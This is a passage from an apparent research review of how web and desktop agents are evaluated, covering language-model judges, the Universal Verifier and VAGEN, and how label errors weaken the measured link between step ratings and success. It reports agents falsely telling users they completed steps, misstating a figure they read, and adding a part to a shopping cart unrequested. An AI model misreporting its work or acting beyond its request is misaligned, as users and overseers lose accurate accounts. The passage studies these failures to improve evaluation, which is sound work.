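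The result depends on the judgment of a single expert, who applied guidelines that the researchers had written themselves. The paper reports no second review of the 30 cases. Every trajectory in the sample already had a success label, so the expert could not have found successful runs that were wrongly labeled as failures.

Agents ran out of steps in 707 of the 1,302 trajectories, and the original reviewers passed 44 of these. The expert's sample also excluded those 44 and came only from the other 312 successes, which the paper describes as the highest-quality ones. The success labels on the 44 may be less reliable, since the agent never declared itself finished, but nobody has measured this.

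If the 27% did apply to the whole collection, the checkers' measured performance could change considerably. Their recall of 55.9% means they passed 165 of the 295 trajectories labeled as successes in the test set. If 79 of those 295 were really failures, 216 successes would remain. The checkers' actual recall would then be 76% if they had rejected all 79 failures, but only 40% if they had accepted them all.

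The reviews by Dong and colleagues count somewhat against the 76% figure. For that figure to be right, about 60% of the apparent false rejects would have to be correct fails. The new reviewers should then have found only three or four false rejects among the 46 fails from WebArena and VisualWebArena, but they found eight. This supports the original labels on the trajectories that the checkers rejected, unless both groups of reviewers were too lenient in the same way.

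## Language-model judges of whole trajectories

Language-model judges don't need a script for each task or hours of human review, so researchers can use them in large evaluations and to train agents on thousands of runs. But a judge's verdicts depend on which parts of the trajectory it receives, how its prompt defines success and which model it runs on.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge that receives only the task and the final screenshot misses anything visible only in earlier screenshots. Cui and colleagues compared several kinds of input on Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs of 361 desktop tasks, using the same judge model each time and checking its verdicts against human labels. The judge matched the human labels on 73.8% of runs when it received only the final screenshot, 79.8% when it also received the full list of actions, and 83.7% when it received the screenshots of the last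 15 steps and no text. The prompts came from different systems, so the input may not explain the whole difference.

Judges of web tasks may also receive the page's structure as text. Lù and colleagues varied what a judge built on GPT-4o mini saw of the page, but always gave it the agent's actions and stated reasoning. Its precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with the page structure, 62.1% with both and 60.7% with neither. The judge could apparently reach most of its verdicts from the actions and reasoning alone.

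Showing the judge the agent's own text is risky because agents often misdescribe what is on the screen. When Cui and colleagues added this text to the screenshots, the judge's accuracy on Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs rose from 83.7% to 84.7%. On the runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, it fell from 86.7% to 85.3%. They attribute this drop, which amounts to only about five runs, to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning.

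A judge's prompt must cover the same questions as guidelines for human reviewers. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tell their judge to assess the result and ignore the path. A task counts as done if the agent completed it midway and didn't later undo it, or if the agent made mistakes but corrected them. The judge returns 1 or 0, a confidence level and a short reason. Lù and colleagues prompt their judge to write out its reasoning and then answer separate questions about success, side effects, efficiency and repeated loops. Another judge in their study, NNetNav, rates the trajectory from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as success.

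### Three judges for web tasks, step by step

The WebVoyager judge and WebJudge were developed for web benchmarks. Rosset and colleagues compare them with Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which does much more work on each trajectory.

| | WebVoyager judge | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | The task itself | Key points extracted from the task | A rubric with points for each criterion |
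| Screenshots | All, or the last 30 | At most the five most relevant | The most relevant for each criterion |
| Action history | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's final answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Outcome verdict | Outcome verdict | Process score, outcome verdict and list of errors |

The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's answer and decides whether the agent completed the task. But the answer may be false, and the decisive screenshot may be one of dozens. WebJudge was designed to address both problems. It extracts the task's key points, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and bases its verdict on the few highest-rated screenshots and the action history. Because it leaves out the final answer, it can miss failures where the agent finds the right information but never gives it to the user.

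The Universal Verifier starts by writing a rubric from the task alone. Early versions wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent's run already met. Early rubrics also included criteria that the user hadn't requested. In one task, the user wanted to find a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers. The old rubric also required ticket prices and links, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

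Next, the verifier rates every screenshot against every criterion. In one example, a user asks the agent to find the men's face wash that GQ or Men's Health recommends and buy it on Amazon. The tenth of the 14 screenshots scores 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase, while the last scores 0 and 10. The verifier then examines the highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion, so evidence for an early part of the task isn't lost among later images.

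The verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots, which take precedence if the two conflict. This can expose invented or distorted claims. In one run, the agent reported that a model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave 2.8%.

A separate check looks for side effects, because a rubric can't list every unwanted action in advance. One user asked only for a comparison of shipping options for a car part, but the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. Such an action loses the agent some process points and almost always makes the outcome a failure. The verifier then judges the outcome and records where each error occurred. For one typical trajectory with 47 screenshots, all this took 65 calls to a language model.

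The rubric also defines what counts as success. In the face-wash task, an agent succeeds if it goes as far as the point of purchase and stops there, because the user had not given explicit permission to pay. Lù and colleagues, however, counted the agent that left the cereal in the cart as a failure because the user had asked it to buy the cereal. The two agents may not have reached the same page, but the cases show how a judge can appear to be wrong when its definition of success differs from the one behind the reference labels.

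### Twelve judges in early 2025

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, built from three designs and several models, against their expert labels. The most precise, GPT-4o with the page structure, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. About 30% of its pass verdicts were therefore wrong. The paper describes this 30% as a share of all trajectories, but the wrong passes made up about 106 of the 1,106 trajectories, or 13% of the 811 that truly failed. By the same calculation, the 12 judges wrongly passed between 12% and 27% of failures, compared with 3.9% for the official checkers.

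Precision also varied by benchmark. The GPT-4o judge's pass verdicts were correct 94.6% of the time on WorkArena, where more than half the runs succeeded, but 63.0% of the time on VisualWebArena and WorkArena++.

The judges mostly overstated success, whereas the checkers understated it. The success rates from the GPT-4o judge were higher than those from the experts by 5.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.0 for the GPT-4o agent, 9.4 for Qwen2.5-VL and only 0.5 for Llama 3.3. The judge sometimes understated success, as it did for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on WorkArena++. Unlike the checkers, it ranked the four agents in the same order as the experts overall. On WebArena, however, it ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts found GPT-4o's success rate to be nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL's.

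Some wrong passes occurred because the judge accepted the agent's account of its own work. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and the judge agreed. In another run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its reasoning.

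In the cereal task, the judge made a different mistake by overlooking the difference between buying a product and adding it to the cart. Judges can also misread an action. One user asked how long the drive was from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to a park. The agent found the answer but then used the action that reports a task as impossible. The judge correctly noted that the travel time was on the screen and passed the run, even though the agent never gave the user the answer.

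Lù and colleagues don't count how often each mistake occurred. Their results also come from models that newer ones have since replaced, so the 70% figure describes judges from early 2025, and current judges may exceed it.

### The Universal Verifier's error rates

Rosset and colleagues tested the three judges on both parts of CUAVerifierBench: the 140 trajectories labeled in-house and the 106 labeled by Browserbase's reviewers. They also ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses. The table gives false-accept rates (FA), false-reject rates (FR) and κ for the outcome labels.

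| Judge | Model | In-house FA | In-house FR | In-house κ | Browserbase FA | Browserbase FR | Browserbase κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

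The Universal Verifier has the highest κ on both sets and by far the fewest false accepts, but it rejects nearly a third of true successes. The GPT-4o judge tested by Lù and colleagues rejected 17% of true successes, although on different trajectories and under a different definition of success.

The 1% false-accept rate is uncertain because it is based on few failures. The published rates imply that 59 of the 140 in-house trajectories were failures, so the verifier wrongly passed fewer than one per run on average. Even a judge that wrongly passed none of the 59 could have a true false-accept rate of up to about 6%. The lead designer also scored successive versions of the verifier against this set's labels during development. The 8% from the Browserbase set is therefore a better guide to how the verifier performs on new trajectories.

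But even a false-positive rate of 8% can make many pass verdicts wrong when few trajectories succeed. In the final Browserbase labels, 17 of the 106 trajectories succeeded. The Universal Verifier passed about 12 of these and about seven of the 89 failures, so its precision was about 62%. The WebVoyager judge's precision on the same set was about 22%. The Universal Verifier's accuracy was 88%, only slightly better than the 84% a judge would have scored by marking every trajectory a failure.

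The same researchers built the verifier, wrote the labeling guidelines and assembled the test set, which gives their verifier an advantage even if the labels are correct. Its prompts contain the definition of success that the reviewers were told to apply, while the other judges kept their original prompts. Some of those judges' false accepts may therefore reflect a different definition of success, such as one that allows a correct answer to pass without visible evidence. Testing all the judges on labels written by another group would show how large the advantage is.

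The human labels also cover only Fara-7B's runs, but Rosset and colleagues ran the verifier on many more trajectories without human labels, including GPT-5's runs on the WebVoyager benchmark. The benchmark's own judge passed 90.6% of these, and the Universal Verifier passed 71.0%. If the verifier had the same error rates as on Fara-7B's runs, rejecting 31% of successes and accepting at most 8% of failures, it could pass at most 69% of runs, even if every run had succeeded. So it probably wrongly rejects a smaller share of successes on GPT-5's runs than on Fara-7B's, and researchers can't assume that its error rates for one agent apply to another.

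### How much comes from a stronger model

Running the WebVoyager judge on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o reduced its false accepts on the in-house set from 45% to 10%, but raised its false rejects from 24% to 44%. WebJudge's false accepts also fell and its false rejects rose. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, because a better model alone did not bring the older judges close to its κ.

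A stronger model may reject more trajectories partly because it detects more small faults but has no instructions on which ones matter. During development, the Universal Verifier marked many trajectories as failures over minor points, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. Its designer then added a general rule to separate such details from critical failures.

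The paper's other tests support only part of the conclusion about design. The design improves agreement when the model is held constant, but the near-zero false-accept rate also requires a strong model. On the in-house set with GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier had a κ of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge, but its false-accept rate was 36%. With o4-mini, it had a κ of 0.59 and a false-accept rate of 15%, compared with 0.44 and 22% for WebJudge.

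The better model made a larger difference on the Browserbase set, where it raised the WebVoyager judge's accuracy from 48% to 74%, closing 26 points of the 40-point gap between that judge and the Universal Verifier. Small differences in κ are weak evidence in any of these comparisons, because the Universal Verifier's own κ varied from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs with identical prompts.

### Judges of mobile agents

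In August 2026, Wang and colleagues released a larger test of judges for agents that operate Android phones. It has 931 trajectories from four agents on 289 tasks. Two to four graduate students labeled each trajectory independently, then discussed any disagreements. Before discussion, 88.4% of pairs of verdicts agreed. About 53% of the trajectories succeeded, so accuracy is more informative here than on the Browserbase set.

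The researchers combined six judge designs with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate judge, which was also one of the simplest, ran on Gemini 3 Flash and received the list of actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. With GPT-5-mini, the same design was right on 90.8% of trajectories. Its accuracy with GPT-5-mini rose slightly to 91.2% when it received 16 screenshots at a higher resolution, and fell to 86.6% when it received 192 at a very low resolution.

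Wang and colleagues did not test the Universal Verifier, so their result applies only to the more complicated designs they compared. It does not directly contradict the claim that the Universal Verifier's elaborate design explains its advantage. Based on its published precision and recall, their best judge accepted about 15% of failures. But it made far fewer false rejections than the Universal Verifier did on web tasks, so a researcher might reasonably prefer either kind of judge.

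The choice of model can change which kind of error is more common. One of the designs, from the benchmark SPA-Bench, wrongly accepted about 8% of failures and missed 21.5% of successes when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Qwen2.5-VL, it accepted about 40% of failures and missed 1.8% of successes.

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in the trajectories that at least four of five judge designs misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 were false rejects, most often because the judges relied on the last screenshot when the evidence of success was in an earlier one. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 were false accepts, typically because the judges missed a condition, such as a requirement to find the nearest parking lot, or accepted a partly finished task. Both models also passed runs because the screen looked right, without checking the answer. Changing the prompt may not fix errors that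 several designs share when they run on the same model.

Lù and colleagues also checked how well each judge reproduced the human ranking of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. More accurate judges generally reproduced it better (rank correlation 0.89), but precision was uncorrelated with ranking quality (0.00). They had chosen precision as their main measure because wrong passes are harmful when researchers use a judge to select training data. Precision alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge whose labels will be compared with step ratings, because false rejects also distort that comparison.

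### A verifier that inspects the environment

Some evidence of success never appears in a trajectory. For instance, if a user asks an agent to change a file's permissions, the screen may look the same whether or not the change took effect. In February 2026, Cui and colleagues presented VAGEN, a verifier that can inspect the machine after the agent has finished.

First, a language model shortens the agent's text to what was on the screen and what the agent did, leaving out its plans. VAGEN reads this summary and the final screenshot, and gives a verdict if the evidence is clear. If it isn't, it opens earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the computer itself only if the evidence is still unclear. For example, if the task was to buy a book, it can open the order page and check whether the book is there.

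VAGEN agreed with human labels on 92.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's desktop runs. The best judge that only read the record agreed on 84.7%, and ProRe, an earlier method that also interacts with the environment, agreed on 87.3%. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B's runs, VAGEN agreed with human labels on 93.4%.

VAGEN's accuracy on Claude's runs was only 83.1% when measured against the benchmark's scripts. The difference from its accuracy against the reviewers' corrected labels is about as large as those corrections could produce, so VAGEN must have passed nearly all the runs that the scripts had wrongly failed. Anyone with only the script labels would have counted the scripts' errors as VAGEN's.

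Much of the improvement comes from the judge's ability to interact with the environment. The judge's accuracy against the script labels fell from 83.1% to 78.5% when it had no tools for inspecting the environment, to 79.4% when it lost only the ability to operate the computer, and to 82.0% when it lost only the shell and Python commands.

VAGEN's precision and recall imply that it still accepted about 11% of Claude's failed runs and 5% of UI-TARS's as successful. VAGEN ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the Claude agent, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes that model tends to make. A stronger agent's failures may also be harder to spot, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

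The method also needs the environment as the agent left it, which makes archived trajectories hard to label. Restoring a saved copy of the machine takes time and storage, and repeating the agent's actions may not lead to the same state. The verifier could also alter the evidence, so when Cui and colleagues ran it several times on one trajectory, they allowed it only to read information. Verifying one of Claude's runs took 17.4 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the original attempt.

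### Does a judge agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

The Universal Verifier had a κ of 0.39 on the Browserbase set against the labels that human reviewers gave before seeing its verdict, while κ between the reviewers was 0.57. It rejected 62% of the trajectories they had labeled as successes. Its κ was 0.58 against the labels they gave after seeing its verdict. Rosset and colleagues compare this higher figure with a κ of 0.53 to 0.57 between reviewers, and report that the verifier agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other.

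The claim does hold for those first labels in raw percentage agreement. The verifier agreed with them on 79% of trajectories, and the reviewers agreed with each other on 79.6%. But the verifier passed only 15 of the 106 trajectories, and most of its agreement was on trajectories that both it and the labels marked as failures. A judge that marked every trajectory as a failure would have agreed with the first labels on 73%.

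Equal agreement would not prove equal accuracy either. Researchers usually compare a judge with a label that combines several people's verdicts, but compare the people with one another in pairs, which favors the judge. In the mobile benchmark, the best judge matched the final labels on 90.9% of trajectories, while pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4%. If the annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would have been right on about 94% of trajectories, above the judge's 90.9%. Comparing each annotator's first verdicts with labels from a separate panel would test this directly.

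A judge that agrees with people on one set of trajectories may also not agree with them on another. According to Rosset and colleagues, the WebVoyager judge originally agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks (κ = 0.70), which matched the agreement between human annotators. In their own tests, the judge's κ values were 0.31 and 0.13. The agents, the underlying model and the definition of success had all changed, so the original result may have been correct for its own data.

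A κ score doesn't show whether a labeler is too lenient or too strict. The Browserbase reviewers' first labels were probably too lenient, judging by their later changes. The verifier was too strict when compared with the final labels, since it missed about a third of the successes but accepted few failures. The same step ratings could therefore look too harsh against the reviewers' first labels and too generous against the verifier's.

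## How label errors weaken the measured link between step ratings and success

Label errors that are unrelated to the step ratings make the ratings look less informative than they are. The size of this effect can be calculated from the checker's error rates and the agents' success rate.

### From step ratings to a single score

Before comparing step ratings with a success label, researchers have to combine each trajectory's ratings into one score. They often use the mean rating, the lowest rating or the share of steps that the rater approved. *VersaPRM* (2025), which scores the steps of written reasoning, defines three options, which are the mean, the minimum and the score of the last step.

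These summaries can rank the same trajectories differently. Suppose an agent takes nine good steps, each rated +1, and then posts its offer under the wrong listing, which is rated −1. A slower agent takes five good steps and five that change little, each rated 0. The agent that chose the wrong listing has the higher mean (0.8 against 0.5) and the higher share of approved steps (90% against 50%). But it has the lower minimum (−1 against 0), and only the minimum reflects that one bad step ruined the task.

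The best way to combine step scores into a single score depends partly on what they mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends multiplying the scores or taking the minimum if each one is the probability that the step is correct. The last score is a better choice if each one forecasts the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, because it already reflects the earlier steps. In the paper's tests, the last score did much better for models trained on such forecasts, but the opposite held for models trained on step judgments by people or language models.

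Fan and colleagues used step ratings to choose the best of eight attempts at GAIA questions. For all five models they tried, choosing the attempt with the highest share of steps rated correct beat choosing the one with the most such steps by 4 to 8 percentage points. But the share can be misleadingly high for an agent that gives up early. The weakest agent in their data, a small Qwen3 model, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped before it could make more mistakes.

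### Comparing the score with the label

One common way to compare the score with the label is to code pass as 1 and fail as 0 and calculate the ordinary correlation. The other is AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half.

For example, three successes with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and two failures with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 form six pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

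The AUC can change greatly depending on how the step scores are summarized. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested scores based on the probability that a model assigns to the text of its own actions. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the AUC was 0.23 using the first turn's score and 0.73 using the average over all turns. An AUC below 0.5 means that failures tended to score higher than successes. The paper's confidence intervals are often wide, so the exact values deserve little weight, but label errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap because both figures use the same labels. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence at its final step predicted the outcome with a mean AUC of 0.85, better than its mean or maximum confidence over all steps.

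The choice of which trajectories to pair also matters. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a step from a success may outrank a step from a failure just because its task was easier. The paper therefore also calculates a within-task AUC, which compares successful and failed attempts only when they are at the same task. This comparison is closer to what a supervisor wants to know about an attempt in progress, but it leaves out tasks the agent always passes or always fails.

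### The loss in correlation

The calculation assumes that, among trajectories with the same true outcome, label errors are unrelated to the score. Among true successes, the checker must reject high-scoring trajectories as often as low-scoring ones, and among true failures it must accept both equally often. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* gives "non-differential bias" as one name for the resulting gap between true and measured performance, which grows as the reference labels become less certain.

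Let S be the score, T the truth (1 for success, 0 for failure) and L the label (1 for pass, 0 for fail). The checker passes a share R of true successes, its recall, and a share F of true failures, its false-accept rate. On average, then, the label is higher by R − F for a true success than for a true failure. Under the assumption, the label is connected to the score only through the truth, so their covariance shrinks by that factor:

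cov(S, L) = (R − F) × cov(S, T)

Dividing by the standard deviations of the score and the label turns the covariances into correlations:

corr(S, L) = corr(S, T) × (R − F) × sd(T) / sd(L)

Everything after corr(S, T) is the correlation between truth and label, as putting T in place of S confirms. The result is therefore a simple product:

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between label and truth

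The checker in the 1,000-trajectory table passes 56% of true successes and 4.6% of true failures, so R − F is 0.514. Of all trajectories, 30% are true successes and 20% pass, so the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.458 for the truth and √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.400 for the label. The correlation between label and truth is then 0.514 × 0.458 / 0.400, or about 0.59.

The checker is right 83.6% of the time, but even a score that matched the truth on every trajectory would have a correlation of only 0.59 with its labels. A true correlation of 0.60 between score and success would therefore appear as 0.35.

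### The loss in AUC

The loss in AUC depends on the checker's precision (84% here) and its negative predictive value, the share of fail verdicts that are right (668 of 800, or 83.5%).

The observed AUC comes from pairs of trajectories, one labeled pass and the other labeled fail. Each label can be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of pair. In the table below, A is the true AUC.

| Labeled pass | Labeled fail | Share of pairs | Chance that the pass has the higher score |
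|---|---|---|---|
| True success | True failure | 0.84 × 0.835 = 70.1% | A |
| True success | True success | 0.84 × 0.165 = 13.9% | 0.5 |
| True failure | True failure | 0.16 × 0.835 = 13.4% | 0.5 |
| True failure | True success | 0.16 × 0.165 = 2.6% | 1 − A |

When both trajectories succeeded or both failed, the pair is a coin toss. When both labels are wrong, the pair counts backwards. Multiplying each share by its chance, adding the four products and simplifying gives:

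observed AUC − 0.5 = (true AUC − 0.5) × (precision + negative predictive value − 1)

The factor for this checker is 0.84 + 0.835 − 1 = 0.675. A true AUC of 0.80 is 0.30 above chance. Multiplying that margin by 0.675 reduces it to about 0.20, so the observed AUC is about 0.70. A score that predicted true success perfectly would have an observed AUC of only 0.84.

The formula gives an average, and a single wrong label can raise or lower the AUC. If the checker wrongly fails one of the three successes in the five-trajectory example, the effect depends on that success's score. The AUC drops from 0.83 to 0.50 if the score was 0.9, and to 0.67 if it was 0.8. It rises to 1.00 if the score was 0.5, because the label now agrees with the low score. If the three errors are equally likely, the average AUC is 0.72. The formula gives the same result, with a factor of 0.67 because all the pass verdicts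 and two of the three fail verdicts are correct.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives the same four terms for scores that predict whether a model's answer is correct. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) gives an equivalent result for training a classifier on faulty labels. That result reduces to the formula above when each misordered pair counts as one error.

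Santilli and colleagues' derivation shows that such errors move the AUC towards 0.5. Their main text calls it "noisy but unbiased", which is misleading if taken to mean its value. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also concludes that random label errors bias the AUC. The errors shrink the AUC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor for every score tested against the same labels, so the better of two step raters should still come out ahead on average, provided that the labels' precision and negative predictive value add up to more than 1.

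However, the gap between the raters shrinks. True AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 would appear as 0.70 and 0.67. A researcher would need roughly twice as many trajectories to detect that smaller difference as reliably.

### The same checker at other success rates

Because precision and negative predictive value change with the success rate, the same checker can weaken the measured link more on one benchmark than on another. The next table varies only the success rate, with the checker's recall fixed at 56% and its false-accept rate at 4.6%.

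| True success rate | Precision | Negative predictive value | Correlation factor | AUC factor | A true AUC of 0.80 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.2% | 97.6% | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 59.1% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 19.4% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

When only 5% of trajectories succeed, most of the pass verdicts are wrong. In 1,000 trajectories, the checker correctly passes 28 of the 50 successes, but it also passes about 43 of the 950 failures. Although the false-accept rate is low, false accepts cause most of the reduction in the AUC factor. Without them, the factor would be 0.98, even though the checker would still miss 44% of successes.

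When 600 of 1,000 trajectories succeed, false rejects are the main reason the measured link weakens. The checker wrongly fails 264 of the 600 successes, and these make up 41% of its fail verdicts. At a 90% success rate, about four in five fail verdicts are wrong, and a good step rater would look barely better than chance.

This checker's errors lower the measured AUC least when the agent's success rate is near 30%, as in the original example, and more for both weaker and stronger agents. A researcher who ran the same step rater on a more capable agent might see the rater's AUC fall from 0.70 to 0.56 and conclude that it couldn't follow the stronger agent's work, even though neither the rater nor the checker had changed.

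*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports a similar pattern for the Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. This coefficient applies when a researcher reduces the step ratings to a single approval or rejection of the whole trajectory. It was near zero for a classifier that was right on 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative ones, when the reference labels contained errors and one class was much more common than the other. According to the paper, such a low value could lead someone to discard a classifier that is accurate enough for its purpose.

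The expert labels that Lù and colleagues collected make it possible to estimate the factor for real checkers.

| Benchmark | Success rate, experts | AUC factor | A true AUC of 0.80 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 38% | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| VisualWebArena | 29% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| AssistantBench | 7% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| WorkArena | 58% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| WorkArena++ | 15% | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The AssistantBench figure rests on only eight successes and could easily be far off, and all five figures depend on the experts being right. Still, the difference between WebArena and WorkArena is large enough to make a worse rater look better. A rater with a true AUC of 0.80 on WebArena would have a measured AUC of 0.66, while one with a true AUC of 0.72 on WorkArena would have a measured AUC of 0.70. Label errors preserve the ranking of raters tested on the same labels, but they can change the ranking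 when results come from different benchmarks.

A judge's accuracy doesn't determine the factor either. On the Browserbase set, where 16% of trajectories succeeded, the Universal Verifier was 88% accurate, and its error rates imply a factor of about 0.56. The most accurate judge of mobile agents was 91% accurate on a set where about half the trajectories succeeded, and its factor was about 0.83. The two accuracies differ by only three points, but a true AUC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.67 with the Universal Verifier's labels and 0.75 with the other judge's.

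### Unreliable ratings weaken the link too

Step ratings also contain errors. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard way to allow for them in 1904. Revelle (2014) writes in *Charles Spearman* that earlier studies had found little correlation between simple mental tests and ratings of intelligence. Spearman argued that these low correlations reflected the quality of the measurements more than the underlying relationship.

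Suppose the observed score X is the score S that an ideal rater would give, plus random noise that is unrelated to anything else. The noise doesn't change the score's covariance with the label, but it makes the scores more spread out, so the correlation with the label is multiplied by sd(S) / sd(X). That ratio is the square root of the score's reliability, which is the share of its variance that isn't noise. Researchers can estimate reliability without knowing S, because it equals the correlation between the scores of two raters who make independent errors of the same size.

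In its classical form, Spearman's formula multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of both reliabilities. For step ratings and success labels, this becomes:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score) × correlation between label and truth

The last term is safer to use than the label's measured reliability. Two checkers with the example's error rates and independent mistakes would correlate at 0.35, and the square root of that is the same 0.59 as before. But running one script twice gives a correlation of 1, because the script repeats all its mistakes. A researcher who put that 1 into the formula would conclude that label errors do not weaken the measured link.

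Published agreement between human step raters suggests that, with a checker like this one, label errors can weaken the measured link more than rating errors do. Wang and colleagues report a κ of 0.869 between an annotator and a reviewer who independently judged whether a step makes progress. κ was 0.767 for the three-value ratings of Fan and colleagues. The second figure may be somewhat high, since both annotators could consult the same official solutions and the same ratings by three language models. When a separate group rated 100 of the trajectories without the models' ratings, it agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement between the original annotators.

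If we treat these κ values as rough reliabilities, their square roots are 0.93 and 0.88. Errors in the ratings then lower a true correlation of 0.60 to 0.56 or 0.53, and errors in the label lower it further to 0.33 or 0.31. However, the κ values describe single steps, and the score of a whole trajectory could be more or less reliable. Averaging over many steps cancels isolated mistakes, but it doesn't correct for a rater who is too lenient on most steps.

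Noise in the score also lowers the AUC, as *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error* (Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu, 2015) explains for medical tests. How much it drops depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread among successes and failures, and their reliability within each group is 0.767, a true AUC of 0.80 drops to 0.77. The example checker's errors then lower it to 0.68.

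### One weak result, several possible causes

An observed correlation of 0.35 could arise in very different situations. The true correlation could be 0.60 if the ratings are perfectly reliable and the labels have the example checker's errors. It could also be 0.60 if the labels are perfect and the ratings have a reliability of 0.35. Or both the ratings and the labels could be perfect, and good steps predict success only weakly.

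In one of the three situations, a researcher should repair the checker. In another, they should train the raters, and in the third, they should accept that approving each step offers little assurance about the outcome. The observed correlation is the same in all three, so it can't show which response is right. Spearman (1910) argued more generally that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well the two things were measured as on the things themselves.

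Published AUCs have the same ambiguity. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) predicts whether an agent solved a command-line task from 12 features of its behavior, such as whether it checked its work before finishing. Its AUCs range from 0.64 to 0.74, and the highest covers about half the distance from chance (0.5) to a perfect 1. The AUC alone doesn't show how accurate the labels are. If they were as faulty as the example checker's, the highest possible AUC would be 0.84, and 0.74 would cover about 70% of the distance from chance to that maximum.

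### Why more trajectories don't remove the error

Collecting more trajectories reduces random variation in the measured AUC but doesn't remove the bias caused by label errors. The table shows approximate 95% intervals around an observed AUC of 0.70 when the true value is 0.80, using a standard formula and the example's 20% pass rate.

| Trajectories | 95% interval for the AUC | Includes the true 0.80? |
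|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 to 0.84 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.66 to 0.75 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.69 to 0.72 | No |

The small study is too imprecise to be of much use, but its interval contains the correct value. The large study would report a precise figure that is wrong by 0.10. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* says that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen" the corresponding loss in correlation. Both intervals also assume that trajectories are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if many trajectories are attempts at the same few tasks.

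Researchers with a limited budget may therefore do better to check some existing labels than to run more agents. Carefully checking even a few hundred would help them tell whether a weak result is due to label errors.

### When errors depend on the score

These formulas all assume that, among true successes and among true failures, label errors are unrelated to the score. This assumption fails if, for example, an agent falsely claims to have finished the task and both the step rater and the judge give it credit. Santilli and colleagues show that label errors can then raise the measured AUC above its true value. The size of the distortion also differs between scores, so a worse step rater can rank above a better one even when researchers test both on the same labels.

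## Errors in step ratings, and errors they share with the success label

Step raters make mistakes too. If those mistakes are unrelated to the checker's, they weaken the measured link between ratings and success, as Spearman described. But if the rater and the checker make mistakes on the same trajectories, the link looks stronger than it is, and a poor rater can score higher than a good one.

### Agreement on single steps

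For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues had an annotator and a more experienced reviewer label each trajectory separately before they compared their labels. Labeling took an annotator 5 to 20 hours per task, and annotators could not use language models. Both answered four questions about each step. The researchers then asked several models the same questions.

| Question | κ between people | Human score | Best model judge's score |
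|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
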